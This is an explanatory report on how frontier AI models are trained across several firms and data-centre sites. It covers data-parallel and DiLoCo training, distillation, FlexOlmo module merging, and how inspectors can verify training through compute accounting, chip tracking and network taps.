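# Verifying and assigning responsibility for frontier AI models built by several firms at several sites

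## What does it mean to build a frontier model across several firms and sites?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini series. It consists of software and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts these weights, and for a frontier model it takes vast amounts of text, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a great deal of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power draw of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

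Few firms control everything needed to build a frontier model. A developer may rent the data centre, buy the chips, license some of the data and start from weights that another company trained. It may also run the training in several data centres at once because no single location has enough power. Anyone who wants to check a statement about the model, or find out who is responsible for it, first has to work out which firm did what and at which site.

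### From raw data to release

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It is no longer near the frontier, but it is a convenient example because OpenAI has spoken publicly about its training stages and its use of several clusters, each a group of chips on one fast network.

The developer of a frontier model first gathers text, much of it from the web, and cleans it. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions filtering and deduplication, the removal of repeated material. Software then cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word.

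Pre-training comes next and teaches the model to predict the next token. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes a loop in which the chips work through a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights, share that update with all the other chips, and start again. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran this loop across several clusters because the computing it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

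Developers measure the effort in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would thus take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, is a different quantity: the speed of a chip or a cluster.)

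A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training changes that by further adjusting the same weights. According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), the firm used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's preferences between answers. Newer models also undergo long periods of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a test. Post-training has grown in importance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI, pressed for time, scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead of starting another months-long pre-training run.

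The last stages are testing and release. OpenAI ran safety evaluations on GPT-4.5, reported that, by its own assessment, the model posed no significant increase in risk over its existing models, and released it as a research preview.

The stages of building a model can happen in different places. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation as parts of one training effort, each with its own requirements. A model can therefore be built at several sites even if each stage runs at only one.

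### What other firms supply

Chips are the most common purchase. Google designs its own, but most other frontier developers rely heavily on Nvidia. Data centres are the second most common. They can involve several firms, and the firm that controls the building is often not the one that trains the model. Microsoft built its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta partly for OpenAI's work, and ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mistral and xAI would also be customers. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe filed for the permit to build a power plant, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

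A developer may license data from a publisher, or get it from a contractor that pays doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers. It may also use data from another firm's product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reportedly contributed "trillions of tokens" of its data to Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (So, 2026, *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*).

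A developer can also skip the first pre-training and start from someone else's base weights, as Cursor did for its coding model, Composer 2. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its pre-training on a mix of data heavy in code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform of a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement.

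Joining a ready-made image encoder to a language model is a smaller example of the same thing. The encoder is a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. A developer can add one to its own model, and that part of the finished product then has its own training history and data.

Reinforcement-learning tasks are an easily overlooked component. Each includes a problem, a software environment in which the model works on it, and a program that scores the result. A vendor who sells these tasks therefore supplies the standard for success as well as the problems, and the model will learn to meet that standard even where it is flawed.

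Other firms may also test the model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a deal to test each other's commercial models (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). They were discussing access to the finished models through the ordinary programming interface, which shows a tester how a model behaves but very little about how it was built.

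### Many sites, many firms

It is easy to run together the spreading of training over sites and the spreading of production over firms. Either can occur without the other:

| | Training at one site | Training at several sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One firm makes the model** | Muse Wonder (Meta, in New Albany, Ohio) | Gemini 2.5 (Google, in multiple data centres) |
| **Several parties contribute** | A joint SpaceXAI and Cursor model on the Colossus 2 data centre (announced while in training) | INTELLECT-1 (contributors on different continents; about 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier) |

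Meta's site consists of several buildings, but *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tightly linked and working as a single machine at one location. The lower left entry is based on Cursor's announcement that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using Colossus 2 and the two firms' "combined data and training techniques". Nvidia made Meta's chips, and neither Meta nor Google publishes a full list of its data suppliers, so "one firm" in the upper row means only that no other firm is publicly known to have shared in the training or supplied the base weights.

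Kryś and colleagues have a similar grid, but they count only the parties that contribute computing. This makes their lower left cell hypothetical, because nobody is known to have pooled several parties' chips in one place for a training run. Data and training work should surely count as contributions too when assigning responsibility, and once they do, the cell is no longer empty.

The same paper proposes a distinction between distributed and decentralised training, terms that people often use interchangeably. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates a run across physically distant pools of computing; in practice, this means one large company and a few large clusters. Decentralised training draws on computing from a community of independent contributors, with no central coordinator. The distinction rests mainly on coordination, and the number of clusters is secondary. Usage has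 not settled (the Transformer article, for example, uses "decentralized" for a company that splits a run among its own data centres), but the distinction matters for oversight because an inspector can approach whoever is in charge of a distributed run, whereas a fully decentralised run would have, in the paper's words, "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

No one has yet trained a frontier model across several firms and sites. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet. The models that start-ups have pre-trained over the internet are small and score below conventionally trained models of similar size. Methods that let sites exchange updates less often may narrow the gap, though *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports tests only on models of up to 9 billion parameters. For now, only very rich companies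 can train a frontier model across several sites, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of it.

### Three arrangements

The best documented arrangement at the frontier is one developer training a model at many sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, as its engineers reported in *Gemini* (2023), and did the same for Gemini 2.5. Kryś and colleagues put GPT-4.5 in the same category. The evidence comes from the developers themselves and gives few details; the distances between the sites, for instance, are not public. More recently, Microsoft built its Fairwater network for training across sites, but its announcement does not name a finished model that trained across both the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites.

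In the second arrangement, one firm, the integrator, combines components from many suppliers, controls the final weights and decides on release. Nearly every frontier developer fits this description in a weak sense, since nearly all of them buy chips or rent buildings. In a stronger sense, the integrator's model incorporates another firm's weights or a large body of its data. A large body of another firm's data went into Grok 4.5, and another firm's weights went into Composer 2. However, Composer 2 is a specialised coding model, and the claim that it scores "at frontier levels" on public coding benchmarks comes from the Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

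In a consortium, several organisations share the work and the decisions, and one member, the coordinator, leads the project and speaks for it. At frontier scale, such a consortium is still only planned. In March 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition. For its first project, NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI would build a base model together on NVIDIA's cloud. Other members would contribute to post-training, including Cursor with evaluation datasets, Black Forest Labs with multimodal expertise and Sarvam with work on Indian languages. In August the final training was still unfinished, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, which relays reporting by The Information. On 1 December NVIDIA said that the first model of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027.

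It is unclear whether Nemotron 4 will really be the work of a consortium. NVIDIA's announcements describe what the members contribute, but not who holds the final weights or who can veto a release. If NVIDIA alone controls both the weights and the release, it is an integrator and the other members are its suppliers, though unusually prominent ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* leans toward this view, describing the coalition more as a way to build momentum for open models than as co-authorship.

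There appears to be no public record of rival firms jointly training a frontier model that has been released. Grok 4.5 comes closest. SpaceXAI said that it trained the model "alongside Cursor", which sells coding models of its own, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. But by the launch in July 2026, SpaceX had already exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, with closing expected in the third quarter, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). The base model from NVIDIA and Mistral would be a better example, since both publish open models and neither has announced a plan to buy the other. Renting from the same provider, as OpenAI and xAI may do at Fairwater, is not joint training, and neither is testing a competitor's product. Nothing public points to a private joint training arrangement, but developers disclose so little about their training that one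 could well exist.

### Verification, audit and accountability

Suppose an integrator says its new model was trained only on licensed data. Three things can happen to that claim, and none of them guarantees the others.

Verification means checking the claim against evidence that does not depend on the integrator's word. The checker has to establish that every dataset on the integrator's list has a valid licence, which mostly means reading contracts. The checker also has to establish that the list is complete, which is much harder. The claim is that the model was trained only on licensed data, so a single unlicensed book would refute it, and valid licences for the listed datasets do not show that nothing else was used. Proof would need a full record of what went into training and a way to tie that record to the finished weights.

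The problem is worse when several firms and sites are involved. In a large run each chip works on only a slice of the data, as Microsoft explains, so the operator of one site could at best vouch for the slices processed there. Building on another firm's base weights is a bigger problem. Cursor puts 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, into its own additional training on top of Kimi K2.5. If Cursor made the claim about licensed data (there is no sign that it has), someone could check all of that additional training and still know nothing about the text Kimi K2.5 was originally trained on.

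An audit is an examination of a model, a process or an organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of it. If the criteria require only that the firm hold a licence for each dataset in its register, an honest auditor may pass a firm whose engineers also used an unregistered archive. The audit will include verification if the criteria require a test of whether the register is complete. An audit can also examine more than whether the training data was licensed, for example whether the firm's procedures would catch an unlicensed file next time, or whether "licensed" may cover text that another model generated after learning from unlicensed books.

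Accountability is an identified party's duty to explain its conduct and bear the consequences if it fails. A firm that guarantees a claim in a contract is answerable for it even if no auditor ever checks it. A successful check may also leave open who is accountable. An investigator might trace an unlicensed archive to a dataset that the integrator bought in good faith, without settling whether the supplier, the integrator or both must answer for it. The law may assign responsibility by role instead of by fault. The EU AI Act, for instance, places duties on the "provider", broadly the firm that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. That firm may not be the one that let the archive in.

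## How do separate sites and components become one model?

How the developer joined the parts strongly affects whether an investigator could trace an unlicensed archive to one site or supplier. Some methods leave a separate record of each contribution, while others blend the contributions so thoroughly that no one can tell from the finished weights who added what.

A developer that spreads a single training run over several sites has to keep several copies of the weights in agreement while they change. If it instead buys or borrows a finished component, it has to make separately trained networks work together.

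### Data-parallel training

In data-parallel training, the standard method, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own slice of each batch of text. From that slice it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange their gradients and average them. With k sites and equal slices, the average is

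g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

and every site uses it to make the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical. The average over the slices equals the gradient for the whole batch. Apart from rounding, the outcome is therefore the same as if one very large site had done all the work.

The exchange happens at every step, so a delay in any part of the process slows the whole job and leaves the other chips idle, as Microsoft explains. Developers have still used the method over some distance. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google used it to split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion parameters (weights) in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

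A data-parallel run can leave checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and a log of the text each site processed at each step. A checker could use a checkpoint and the next batch of text to repeat a step and compare the result. The sites' copies of the model should also match after every step, so comparing a short digital fingerprint from each site would show whether they were all training the same model. The gradients are too large to store. For a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes per number, each site produces 200 gigabytes of gradients per step. Eight sites would produce about 100 petabytes in 64,000 steps.

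### DiLoCo

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way for sites to exchange updates far less often. In the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed (the name stands for Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains alone for hundreds of steps at a time. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with a copy of the same weights, θ₀.
2. Site i trains its copy on its own data for H steps and ends up with different weights, θᵢ. For these inner steps it uses AdamW, a common rule for turning gradients into changes.
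3. The site sends off the difference between its starting and final weights: Δᵢ = θ₀ − θᵢ.
4. The system averages the differences from all k sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer update treats this average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ).
6. The new weights go back to every site, and the next round begins.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ₀, which amounts to averaging the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. In one standard form, with v as the accumulated movement, the update is

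v_new = μv + Δ

θ_new = θ₀ − α(Δ + μv_new)

where α sets the size of the update and μ sets how much of the earlier movement survives.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.80 while another moves it to 0.90. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. With α = 0.7, μ = 0.9 and no movement from earlier rounds, v_new is 0.15 and the outer update sets the weight to 1 − 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.80. This is further than plain averaging would move it, in the same direction that both sites did.

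Unlike data-parallel training, DiLoCo does not reproduce what a single site would have done, so whether it works has to be tested by experiment. In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues gave eight workers different kinds of web text and had them exchange differences every 500 steps, for 128 rounds. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Data-parallel training with the same amount of computing and data reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But these models were tiny, the largest with 400 million parameters.

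DiLoCo's updates would be much easier for an inspector to archive than the gradients of a data-parallel run. Each site sends one update per round, and a log can record who sent it, when, and from which starting weights. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the updates from eight sites over 128 rounds would take about 205 terabytes, which is trivial for a frontier developer to store. But someone must save the updates before they are averaged, because an inspector could not recover them from the new weights alone. An average of 0.15, for example, could come from 0.20 and 0.10 or from 0.15 twice. Even a saved update shows only how a site changed the weights, not which text caused the change. That gap matters most where strangers contribute computing, as they did for Covenant-72B, whose organisers had to screen the updates they received.

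### Why the interval matters

Suppose several sites are training a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes. A full update is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a link that carries 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), it takes 320 seconds to send. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing depends almost entirely on the interval:

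| Steps between exchanges | Time computing | Time sending | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 320 s | 3% |
| 10 | 100 s | 320 s | 24% |
| 100 | 1,000 s | 320 s | 76% |
| 500 | 5,000 s | 320 s | 94% |

To reach 94% while synchronising at every step, the sites would need a link of 2,500 Gbps, exactly 500 times as fast.

The example leaves out two complications with opposite effects. Data centres that pass updates around a ring may have to send more than one full copy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* uses a factor of 2(n − 1)/n for n data centres, which is 1.75 for eight and would lower the 94% to 90%. But a site can also keep training while its update is on the way, which removes much of the waiting.

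### Decoupled DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo sends the whole update at once, and every site has to finish its steps before the round can end. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the network, but a stalled site still holds up all the others. In April 2026, Google researchers introduced a version without this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

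The system has several learners and one syncer. Each learner is a group of chips with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data, and it never waits for another learner. The syncer runs on ordinary processors. It keeps the shared weights, collects fragments from the learners, merges them, applies the outer update and sends the result back. Google's experiments used 24 fragments, each synchronised once every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step.

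The syncer can go ahead with a fragment from a single learner. If there is time to spare before the result is due, it waits briefly for more, a delay that the researchers call a grace window. It then weights each learner's contribution by

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

counting from the last time the learner received that fragment. If two learners process the same amount of text per step and one has taken twice as many steps, its contribution counts double.

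Averaging was also more complicated than in the original method. The learners' updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so an ordinary average of eight updates is only about a third as long as each one. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model.

Because no learner waits for another, the sites do not need identical chips. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added another 10% of variation artificially. When the syncer waited for all eight, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it proceeded with the first to report, that share rose to 100%, but the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept useful work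 at 100%.

The comparisons with data-parallel training mix real runs and simulations:

| Comparison | How Google obtained it | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions | Real run | About as fast as in one data centre | More than 10 to 20 times slower |
| Average benchmark scores, 9-billion-parameter model | Real training | Text 68.0, vision 55.3 | Text 67.8, vision 56.2 |
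| Time spent on useful work, 1.2 million chips with frequent failures | Simulated | 88% | 58% |
| Bandwidth needed to compute 90% of the time (5 billion parameters, two data centres, 1-second steps) | Simulated | 1.7 Gbps | 104 Gbps |

The run across four regions, which used eight learners, is the most relevant to multi-site training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, puts the links at 2–5 Gbps, which existing internet connections between data centres can supply. But the paper itself calls its speed comparison with data-parallel training "somewhat contrived", because the team reserved no extra bandwidth for either method, and anyone planning a large data-parallel run would do so. The run is therefore good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works over ordinary links, but little evidence of how it would compare with data-parallel training on a network built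 for the purpose.

The announcement makes two of the simulated gaps look wider than they need to. It reports 27% useful time for data-parallel training on a system that cannot continue without its failed chips, whereas the 58% in the table is for a system that can. Its bandwidth chart compares 198 Gbps with 0.84 Gbps for eight data centres, but the lower figure includes compressing the updates to 4 bits per number. Without compression it is 3.3 Gbps, which is still sixty times less than 198 Gbps.

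Decoupled DiLoCo and data-parallel training produce models of similar quality. In the main comparison, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on vision tests at all three model sizes. In a longer training run of 1.3 trillion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter Decoupled DiLoCo model beat its data-parallel counterpart on both text and vision. It is unknown whether these results hold for a frontier model.

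Decoupled DiLoCo leaves unusually good evidence because its designers needed a way to reproduce training runs. The order in which updates arrive depends on network delays and failures, so repeating a run from the same starting point would normally give different weights. The system therefore keeps an "event tape" that records, at every step, which messages each worker has received, how many tokens each learner has processed, and when a learner fails or recovers. Google can use the tape to replay a run and get bit-for-bit identical weights.

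The tape would be valuable to an inspector, but it records the order of events, not the training text. To replay the run, the inspector would also need the original data, software and starting weights, and a great deal of computing. Checkpoints are also harder to use than in a data-parallel run. The learners' copies of the model differ at any given moment, so an inspector can't verify them by matching fingerprints, and the system leaves failed learners out of its checkpoints.

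### Building faster links instead

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's approach to the same problem, a dedicated optical network called the AI WAN that connects its Fairwater sites to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in one year, some of it newly built and some repurposed from cable it had bought years earlier.

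The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A signal in fibre covers that distance in about 6 milliseconds, which hardly matters if a training step takes seconds. The capacity of the link between the sites matters far more, but Microsoft's announcements do not give it. They describe conventional data-parallel training.

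Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025, but the Wisconsin data centre officially opened only in June 2026 (ServerNews, *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026). A full-scale run across both sites is very unlikely to have begun before then.

Epoch AI has worked out what conventional training would require on a much larger scale. Its hypothetical run would draw 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. The run would use some 3.7 million GPUs to train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days.

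The design depends on very large batches. Each contains 1.1 billion tokens and takes about 5 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows the exchange between sites to add at most 5%, or 250 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending 72 trillion numbers of 2 bytes each takes about another 190 milliseconds if neighbouring sites are linked at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit.

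A single link of that kind would have almost three times the capacity of Microsoft's entire general-purpose wide-area network, which Converge Digest reports as more than 2 petabits per second. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network connecting the data centres would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres themselves and another $150 billion for the servers. If those estimates are roughly right, a rich developer does not need DiLoCo to train across sites. Using DiLoCo to exchange updates every 500 steps would cut the required capacity to around 10 terabits per second, but Google has tried the method across regions only on a model 6,000 times smaller.

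Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can find enough power. More sites mean more permits and more links that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than any long-distance network can provide.

The operator of a dedicated network can measure how much data passes between sites and when, which provides evidence that the training software does not produce. Data-parallel training should produce a regular exchange of data, roughly equal in size to the model, once per step. However, Microsoft designed Fairwater to switch between pre-training, reinforcement learning and other work, so traffic alone would not reveal what a customer was training.

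The traffic records may also be split among several firms. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. QTS owns the buildings, Zayo provides the fibre, and DriveNets and WEKA supply the networking and storage. An inspector seeking the full record of a run on that cluster might have to approach all four suppliers, as well as WhiteFibre and its customer.

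### Components with a history of their own

An image encoder and a language model use different internal representations. The encoder outputs one list of numbers for each patch of a picture, but the lists are the wrong length for the language model and their values are not in a form it can use. A developer that combines the two therefore adds a small connecting network. If the encoder produces 1,024 numbers per patch and the language model works with 4,096 per token, a connector with about 4 million weights can convert one to the other.

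The developer often trains only the connector at first, using pictures paired with descriptions, and freezes the other two networks so their weights do not change. Later it may train all three together. If the encoder stays frozen, its weights in the finished model are identical to the original's, and anyone who has both files can confirm the match. Further training makes the match approximate and open to dispute, as a Korean dispute over an encoder showed.

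When a firm continues training from another firm's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, no such boundary remains, because the further training can change every weight. The model can also lose old abilities as it gains new ones.

Training a model further on one kind of data can badly weaken its other abilities. In an experiment at Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025, *FlexOlmo*) took a general model with 7 billion parameters and continued its training on computer code alone. Its average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 1.1 to 21.0, but its average on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 68.7 to 40.5. Developers usually mix general text into the new data to limit such losses.

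The best evidence of a continued run is the checkpoint it started from. If that checkpoint is public, an inspector with access to the new weights can measure how far they differ from it and check whether the two models have the same layer sizes and tokenizer. Without access to the weights, an outsider has little evidence beyond the developer's statements and the model's behaviour.

In distillation, no weights change hands at all. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, it trains the student to reduce

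loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. This gives the student more information than ordinary text does. A web page might continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", whereas a teacher could give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, and so also convey which mistakes are plausible. Through a commercial interface, a developer often gets only the teacher's text and trains on that as if a person had written it.

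Distillation is the hardest of these methods to prove from the finished model, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. Most of the evidence is in the stored teacher outputs and the access logs of the firm that runs the teacher. The student may also reproduce recognisable patterns from the teacher's text, but it could have learned them from copies of that text on the public web.

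### Merging separately trained modules

Several parties can also train their own versions of a model and combine them afterwards. The crudest way is to average the weights, which researchers call a model soup. Douillard and colleagues note that DiLoCo reduces to this if the sites exchange updates only once, at the end, and use plain averaging. As evidence, the averaged model has the same weakness, because nobody can identify the original models from it unless someone has kept them.

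Averaging the models' weights also works poorly when the parties' data have little in common. Shi and colleagues started with a public model that had an average score of 36.9 on their tests, and trained separate versions of it on mathematics, code and educational text. Averaging the versions' weights produced a model that scored 39.6. Keeping the versions separate and combining their predictions raised the score to 43.4.

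FlexOlmo, their own design, reached 47.8. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which some layers contain several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Normally a developer trains the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo lets each data owner train one expert privately:

1. Ai2 trains a public model and gives every data owner a copy.
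2. The owner builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model. One stays frozen, as do the other layers that the experts will share. The owner trains only the second expert, on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, rᵢ, a list of numbers that indicates which tokens suit its expert. The starting value is an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
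4. The owners hand over their experts and router vectors but keep their data. Ai2 places the experts side by side and stacks the vectors to form the router.

For a token that the model represents internally as x, the router scores each expert by multiplying rᵢ and x. It picks the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion:

y = Σ sᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and sᵢ is the weight given to that output based on the expert's score. Because no owner has compared its expert with another owner's, every private expert receives a small scoring penalty and must clearly outscore the public one. Ai2 can optionally tune the finished router on public text that resembles the private data.

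The private experts can work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public expert. When the researchers left out this coordination, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 (both without the optional tuning), barely above the public model's. Starting from the same weights is therefore not enough to make modules from different firms work together.

The largest FlexOlmo combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. Across 31 tasks it averaged 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best rival method of merging. (That is a gain of about 24% over the public model. The paper's abstract claims 41%, which is hard to square with its own averages.)

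Keeping the data apart lowered performance in the smaller test with four experts. A conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8, though it used about twice the computing. When trained with the same computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

FlexOlmo demonstrates how firms could cooperate, but no firms took part. One research team trained all the experts and simulated the private owners, using datasets that were mostly public or formerly public. The models are also far below the frontier.

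Its design does leave clearer evidence in the finished model than any other merging method described here. Each expert is a separate block of weights that comes from one owner and one dataset. An inspector can check that the shared layers still match the public model and remove an expert to see what it contributed. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

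Removing an owner's part is also meant to withdraw its data completely. That follows from the design as long as nobody trains the parts together after the merger. The optional router tuning weakens the guarantee slightly because it adjusts all the router vectors at once, using public text that owners chose for its similarity to their private data.

While an expert is part of the model, prompts can extract some of the expert's training data. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, prompted the model with the opening of each, and counted how often it reproduced the continuation almost word for word. It did so for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on them. A match can suggest that a particular document was in an owner's data. But the other 99.3% produced no match even though they were also in the training set, so an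 inspector who found no match could not conclude that the owner hadn't used a document.

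## How can an outsider check what training each site did?

Suppose a developer says that its model was trained jointly at eight sites over 90 days. To check this, an inspector has to find out which chips trained the model, how many operations they performed, and what data and software they used. The inspector also has to confirm that all the sites were training the same model, which means checking that the weights or updates sent from one site were the ones that arrived at the next.

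A developer's declaration may be true but incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires inspectors to confirm both that the declared training happened as described and that nobody did a large amount of undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Inspectors can test the declaration by re-running parts of the training. They usually start looking for undeclared work by counting the chips.

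### Counting chips and operations

Compute accounting compares the work that a developer's chips could have done with the work that the developer says they did. The available computing is roughly

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. If the eight sites hold 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and run them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP must then explain what the chips did with the other 6 × 10²⁵.

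The unexplained remainder depends heavily on the utilisation figure, falling to about 2 × 10²⁵ at 30% and rising to about 9 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to estimate how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how ready the various sources of evidence are:

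| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip types, chip-hours, power and network use | Deployable now |
| Inspection of the site | Which equipment is there | Deployable now |
| Power readings for the whole facility | The rough scale of computing | Deployable now |
| Registry of chips | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chips | Operations each chip performed | Needs research and development |

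"Near-term" here means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The counters are the furthest off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and a further 4 years before enough chips have them. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and they would do little to stop an owner from falsifying them.

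All of this evidence is about how much computing a site did. Power readings do not show whether the site was training AI or running a climate simulation, and a bill for chip-hours does not list the training data. Software can guess the type of work from power and network use, and in one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But Ansari reports no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work, and accuracy drops when a developer spreads training over several providers.

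Separate ownership creates a bigger problem, because each provider has records only of its own customers. The inspector has to collect the records from all eight sites and add them up. If the developer also used a ninth site, owned by a company it never mentioned, the records from the other eight will still be consistent with each other. To close this gap, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards. This is plausible because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, according to Ansari). However, as Shavit acknowledged, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments might never locate some of them.

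### Recording the traffic between machines

A network tap is a device that reads the data passing through a cable. A tap at one site can compute a hash of every outgoing update, and a tap at another site can compute a hash of every incoming one. A hash is a short value that changes if the data change, so matching hashes show that the update arrived intact. This is the most direct evidence that one site's output became the next site's input.

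Taps also guard against invented records. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a developer that produces all the evidence itself could fabricate a consistent account of training that never took place. If the inspector owns the tap, the developer's account has to match the tap's record, which the developer did not write.

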